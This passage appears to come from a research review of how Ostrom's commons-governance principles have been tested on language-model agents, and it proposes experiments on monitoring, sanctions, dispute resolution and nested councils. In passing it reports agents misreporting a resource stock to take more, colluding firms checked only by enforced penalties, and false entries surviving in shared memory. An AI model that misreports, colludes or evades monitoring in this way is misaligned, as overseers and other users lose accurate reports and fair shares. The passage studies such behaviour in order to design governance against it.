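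The rule must also affect behavior. Researchers could test this, as they couldn't in a village, by copying a simulation halfway through, erasing every record of the rule from one copy, and introducing the same offender into both. If only the group with the rule restrains the offender, the rule has some effect on behavior. If both groups keep taking 10 units each and treat the offender the same way, their restraint probably comes from the model.

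Several variations would test the remaining explanations. Researchers could make the fish triple instead of double, reword the prompts according to a plan fixed in advance, and mix models from different companies. They could also replace members one at a time until no founder remained. They would need about 32 runs per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 60 and 90 percent.

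Bin Tareaf's benchmark includes a three-grade scale for such claims. A finding is exploratory if it appears in one model under standard conditions. It is robust if it keeps its direction in at least 80 percent of the variations, across at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs are reversed. The highest grade also requires the finding to match both human behavior and its cause. In 9,115 runs, only the formation of conventions qualified as robust, and no finding reached the highest grade.

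The second grade is the better target for self-governance, because agents could sustain a lake through an institution that no village has ever used, and that institution would still be their own.

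## Which of the eight principles have been tested

Ostrom derived her principles from human communities. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that researchers can't assume such principles work for agents and should treat each one as a hypothesis. A fair test compares groups that have a feature with otherwise identical groups that lack it. By that standard, researchers have tested collective choice most often. They have also tested penalties often, but rarely whether penalties should start small. No study seems to have isolated any of the last three principles: ways to settle disputes, recognition by outside authorities, and nested organization.

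The table splits each of three principles in two, as Cox and colleagues did in their review. Its third column shows whether each arrangement was imposed, offered, authored or spontaneous.

| Principle | Have researchers varied it? | Origin | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Who may use the resource | Yes, through removal and exit. Rehm's groups passed 1.6% of exile laws that named a victim | Authored exile, offered groups | Groups that decide whom to admit |
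| 1B. Where the resource ends | No | Imposed | A resource that crosses a group's borders |
| 2A. Rules that fit local conditions | Partly. In *Internal vs. External*, fixed rules went from best to worst when the payoffs changed | Imposed and authored | Rules swapped between environments |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | No | Imposed | Unequal duties that match or don't match benefits |
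| 3. Collective choice | Yes. Gupta and colleagues' groups lasted longer with a vote | Offered elections, authored laws, spontaneous quotas | The same rule, chosen by one group and imposed on another |
| 4A. Monitoring the users | Yes, by hiding catches. *Theory of Scene* found little difference | Imposed | Inspections that cost something |
| 4B. Monitoring the resource | Yes. Kings free to misreport the stock took a larger share in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | Imposed, with one spontaneous working group | Monitors with no other power, whom users can dismiss |
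| 5. Graduated sanctions | Size yes, graduation no. Larger fixed penalties let punishers persist in Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' groups | Imposed and offered | Graduated and flat penalties of equal average cost |
| 6. Ways to settle disputes | Only along with other changes. Wang and colleagues' workers sued half as often under biased courts and lawmakers | Imposed | An arbiter added on its own |
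| 7. Right to organize | No | Imposed | An authority that can void local rules |
| 8. Nested organization | No. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' groups competed with nothing above them | Offered groups on one level | A council above several groups |

### What the better-tested principles still lack

A vote gives a group a rule and also gives its members a say in it, and no experiment has separated the effects of the two. Researchers could record every policy that a group adopts in Gupta and colleagues' fishery, then impose the same policies in the same rounds on a second group that can't vote. Agents in that fishery can disobey, so better compliance in the first group would be evidence that having a say matters.

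Monitoring is usually free. In Gupta and colleagues' model, an agent's savings change each round as follows:

savings(next) = savings + catch − food eaten − γ × *B* − β × *V*.

*B* is 1 if the agent punished another agent, and *V* is 1 if another agent punished it, so γ is the amount an agent loses by punishing and β is the amount it loses when punished. The formula deducts nothing for inspecting another agent's catch.

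*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) relies on users to report one another's behavior. In its donation game, the recipient sees what the donor did and tells the whole community, so everyone else depends on a message that may be false. The paper proves that such messages can sustain cooperation in a game with no fixed end, for example if recipients tell the truth and others punish the reported defectors. But the recipient still learns what happened without spending any effort or resources.

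Faulkner and colleagues compared elected leaders with fixed ones, and Seyedin and colleagues did the same with managers. These comparisons come close to testing whether monitors should answer to users, but the leaders also set the agenda and the managers could punish, so neither isolates monitoring. Researchers could have a group appoint an inspector that only reports catches, and vary whether the members may dismiss it.

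The best example of graduated sanctions comes from a market rather than a commons. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of firms that could raise their profits by dividing two products between them. A supervising program gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and restored firms that improved. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent, with 90 runs per condition. A written ban without enforcement made no reliable difference.

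The experiment had no condition with a flat fine, so the improvement could have come from enforcement alone. Garrido-Merchán's statement of the principle also requires penalties to come from other users or accountable officials, but the firms had no control over the program.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' own condition for deterrence makes the missing comparison more interesting. A penalty deters collusion if

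*p* × *S* ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is its expected cost. Only the product matters, so a flat fine with the same expected cost should deter a calculating firm equally well. Graduation is more likely to help when some violations are accidents. Fines of 1, 3 and 8 units cost a three-time offender the same 12 units as a flat fine of 4, but a member who slips once pays 1 instead of 4. An experiment could compare these schedules in a fishery where nets occasionally bring in more than an agent intended.

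### Admitting newcomers

Most experiments on membership test how groups exclude a member. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), two votes are enough to exclude a member of a four-player group for one round. *Reading the Room* (2026) follows a newcomer that doesn't know a community's norm. The other agents send it refusals until its answers comply, which tests whether the newcomer can learn the norm but not whether the community would admit the newcomer.

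Rehm's law interface already lets agents cap the number of members, but no new agent ever applies. Suppose one applied every other round. The plentiful lake's yield of 50 units supports seven members taking 7 units each. If an eighth joined and everyone took 7 units, a full lake would fall to 88 units, then 64, then 16, which is too little to feed the group in the fourth round.

Researchers could compare groups that vote on each applicant with groups that must accept everyone. In a third condition, the program would stop admissions at seven, to show how well a suitable limit works when members don't have to agree on it. The main outcome would be the number of members who have enough to eat in the final round.

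### Rules that fit the place

*Internal vs. External* provides the closest test of whether rules fit their environment, because it varied the multiplier on contributions to the shared pool. Contributing benefits the group at 1.5 and destroys value at 0.75. These are the scores, with higher numbers being better:

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents wrote | Outside rules, designed for 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
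| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Groups that wrote their own rules did better than groups without rules at every multiplier, although their lead shrank from 0.048 to 0.023. However, the researchers moved only the outside rules between environments. They would have to move the agents' rules too to find out whether those rules suited the conditions in which the agents wrote them.

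Gupta and colleagues' two lakes would work well for this. Fishing at the rich lake's limit of about 23 percent would shrink the harsh lake's stock by at least 7.7 percent every round. The harsh lake's limit of 9 percent would be safe in the rich lake, but the ten villagers would catch only 25 fish a round in total instead of 45.

Groups in each lake would write rules, and new groups would then live under either local or borrowed ones. Researchers could measure fit as

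average result with local rules − average result with borrowed rules.

Averaging over both lakes keeps the richer lake's rules from looking better than they are. In a second stage, the groups could amend the borrowed rules, and researchers could count how many rounds the repairs take.

### Work in proportion to water

Nobody has tested whether agents behave differently when their duties match their benefits. An irrigation system would suit this test better than a lake, because users have to maintain a canal as well as draw water from it. Shi and colleagues' simulation of farming in the Amu Darya basin could serve as the setting.

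Suppose five farmers receive 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent of the water from a canal. In one condition, each farmer's share of the maintenance work matches their share of the water. In the other, the order is reversed, so the farmer with the least water owes the most work. The total amounts of water and work are the same in both conditions.

The outcomes would be the share of the required work that the farmers do and how long the canal lasts. Each farmer's share of the water would need to stay fixed. If extra work earned extra water, farmers might work harder just to get it, whether or not they thought the arrangement was fair.

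### A disputed catch report

Several systems include a way to handle conflict. Faulkner and colleagues count open discussion in their fishery as conflict resolution, but their groups without leaders could talk too. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) compares direct negotiation, mediation and procedural rules for agents with competing aims on a power grid. The comparison is useful, but Ostrom's principle also covers disputes about whether someone broke a rule.

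*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system whose agents share written memories. Before the system had a review process, one automatically saved file kept three false entries until an audit found them. A human operator now makes the final decision on what enters the shared memory. The case illustrates the need for an arbiter, but without a comparison group it doesn't measure the benefit of having one.

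Disputes rarely arise in a simulated fishery because the catch reports are always correct. Researchers could make the program overstate one report in ten, listing 15 units when an agent took 10. Five agents generate 60 reports in a year, so about six would be false. Members could fine anyone whose reported catch exceeded the quota, and the accused could object:

| Condition | What happens after an objection |
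|---|---|
| Discussion | The group talks, and each member decides whether to impose a fine |
| Evidence | The program also publishes the true catch |
| Arbiter | The program publishes the true catch, and an arbiter decides whether fines stand |
| Expensive arbiter | The same, but objecting costs 5 units |

The second condition is needed because an arbiter with access to the records provides better information as well as a decision. If evidence alone works as well as an arbiter, the group needed accurate records more than it needed an arbiter. The last condition tests Ostrom's requirement that dispute resolution be low-cost. Researchers should measure how many honest agents pay fines, how often they retaliate by overfishing, and how long the lake's fish last.

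### An authority that can void local rules

Every simulation has an outside authority, because the program decides which actions are possible. Rehm's validator also cancels the parts of laws that break its limits and notifies the agents. But it treats all groups alike, so the experiment can't show how much recognition matters.

Ruan and Zhang include the right to organize in the plan for AgentCity, their proposed economy of agents. They count this principle as present when outsiders can't override the contracts that agents deploy. In the full version, though, a panel of human adjudicators can freeze operations and amend the constitution, so the agents' right would still have limits.

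Rehm's plentiful lake is a good place to test recognition, since lawmaking seems to have helped there. A scripted district official could void every third law one group passes, regardless of its content. A second group would face no vetoes. The last group would lose every third law to a software fault, which the program would announce. A veto removes a useful law and may also discourage the group from making another, and comparing the first and last groups would help separate these effects.

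If the second and third groups do equally well, losing laws probably does little harm. If the group with vetoes does worse than the group with faults, the agents are responding to the official, not just to the lost laws. Researchers should also count the proposals that follow the first veto. They could add a condition in which the official's power is announced but never used, since uncertainty might be enough to stop agents from putting effort into rules.

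Such an experiment would need many more runs than Rehm's five per model. If vetoes removed the whole benefit of lawmaking, the share of runs without starvation would fall from 75 to 52.5 percent, and detecting that drop with 80 percent probability would take about 71 runs per condition.

### Two villages and a council

Ruan and Zhang count AgentCity's combination of three branches and an economic layer as nested organization. But a legislature, an executive and a court divide the work of one government rather than link several self-governing groups.

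A real river system would provide a better model. *Who Speaks for the Water?* (2026) simulates part of the Longaví basin in Chile to study how arguments and unequal power influence decisions about water. One water board there has jurisdiction over farmland served by 22 irrigation canals. Researchers could extend the simulation by giving each canal its own assembly below the board.

Two connected lakes would be simpler. Suppose the upper lake yields 50 units a month, and every unit its village lets through becomes two for the village below. If the upper village keeps everything, it catches 50 units and the lower village catches none. If it lets 20 through, it catches 30 and the lower village catches 40, for a total of 70. The upper village has no reason to do this unless it gets something back. If the lower village hands over 25 units, the upper village ends up with 55 and the lower village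 with 15, so both have more than if the upper village had kept everything.

The experiment would compare three arrangements:

- Each village sets its own limits and can negotiate with the other.
- All ten agents meet in one assembly that decides everything.
- Each village sets its own limits, while a council of delegates decides how many fish to let through and how many units to hand back.

Only a village's members would see the condition of its lake, which would give local decisions some advantage. The outcomes would be the total catch, how equally the villages share it, and how quickly each village adjusts its limits after a bad month. Since the first arrangement allows negotiation, negotiation alone could not explain any advantage of the third. Telling only some groups how fish move between the lakes would also test whether clear boundaries around the resource help.

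### Why one principle at a time can mislead

Ostrom expected the principles to support one another, so an experiment that adds only fines or only monitoring could show no benefit even if the two together would save the lake.

Ostrom's laboratory results show how large this problem can be. These are the earnings of groups with 25 tokens per person, as a share of the best possible gain and after subtracting the cost of fines:

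| | No fines | Fines | Effect of fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 21% | 9% | −12 points |
| One discussion | 55% | 67% | +12 points |

Fines had a substantial effect in both rows, but in opposite directions, so their average effect is zero. The difference between the two effects, 24 points, is called an interaction. Groups with fines also had better monitoring, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fines.

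A factorial design measures interactions by testing every combination of the chosen features. Monitoring, graduated sanctions and collective choice would be a sensible first set, because Ostrom's explanation connects them closely. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. With ten runs of each combination, any given feature would be present in 40 of the 80 runs. The comparison should reveal that groups with sanctions but no monitoring have to rely on rumor or guesswork.

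Experiments that vary several factors at once are practical with language-model agents. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) used a factorial design with 36 combinations in a public goods game, varying the model, the share of "anchor" agents in the group, whether behavior was public, and whether the agents knew when the game would end. Three runs of each combination gave 108 sessions of ten agents each.

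AgentCity's planned experiment also refers to all eight principles, but it adds them in bundles:

| Version | Principles added |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Clear boundaries |
| Rules in prompts | Monitoring, graduated sanctions |
| Enforced contracts | Rules that fit, collective choice, right to organize |
| Full system | Conflict resolution, nested organization |

Ruan and Zhang expect this sequence to show how much each mechanism contributes. It can show how much each bundle adds to the previous ones, but not whether voting matters more than protection from outside interference, or whether voting would work without sanctions. They plan ten runs of each version, or 40 in total. The same number of runs could instead cover all eight combinations of three principles, with five runs of each.

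Five runs would be enough only for very large effects. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Testing every combination of the eight principles would require 256 versions of the simulation. A carefully chosen set of 64 could estimate the effect of each principle and each pair if larger combinations have little effect of their own.
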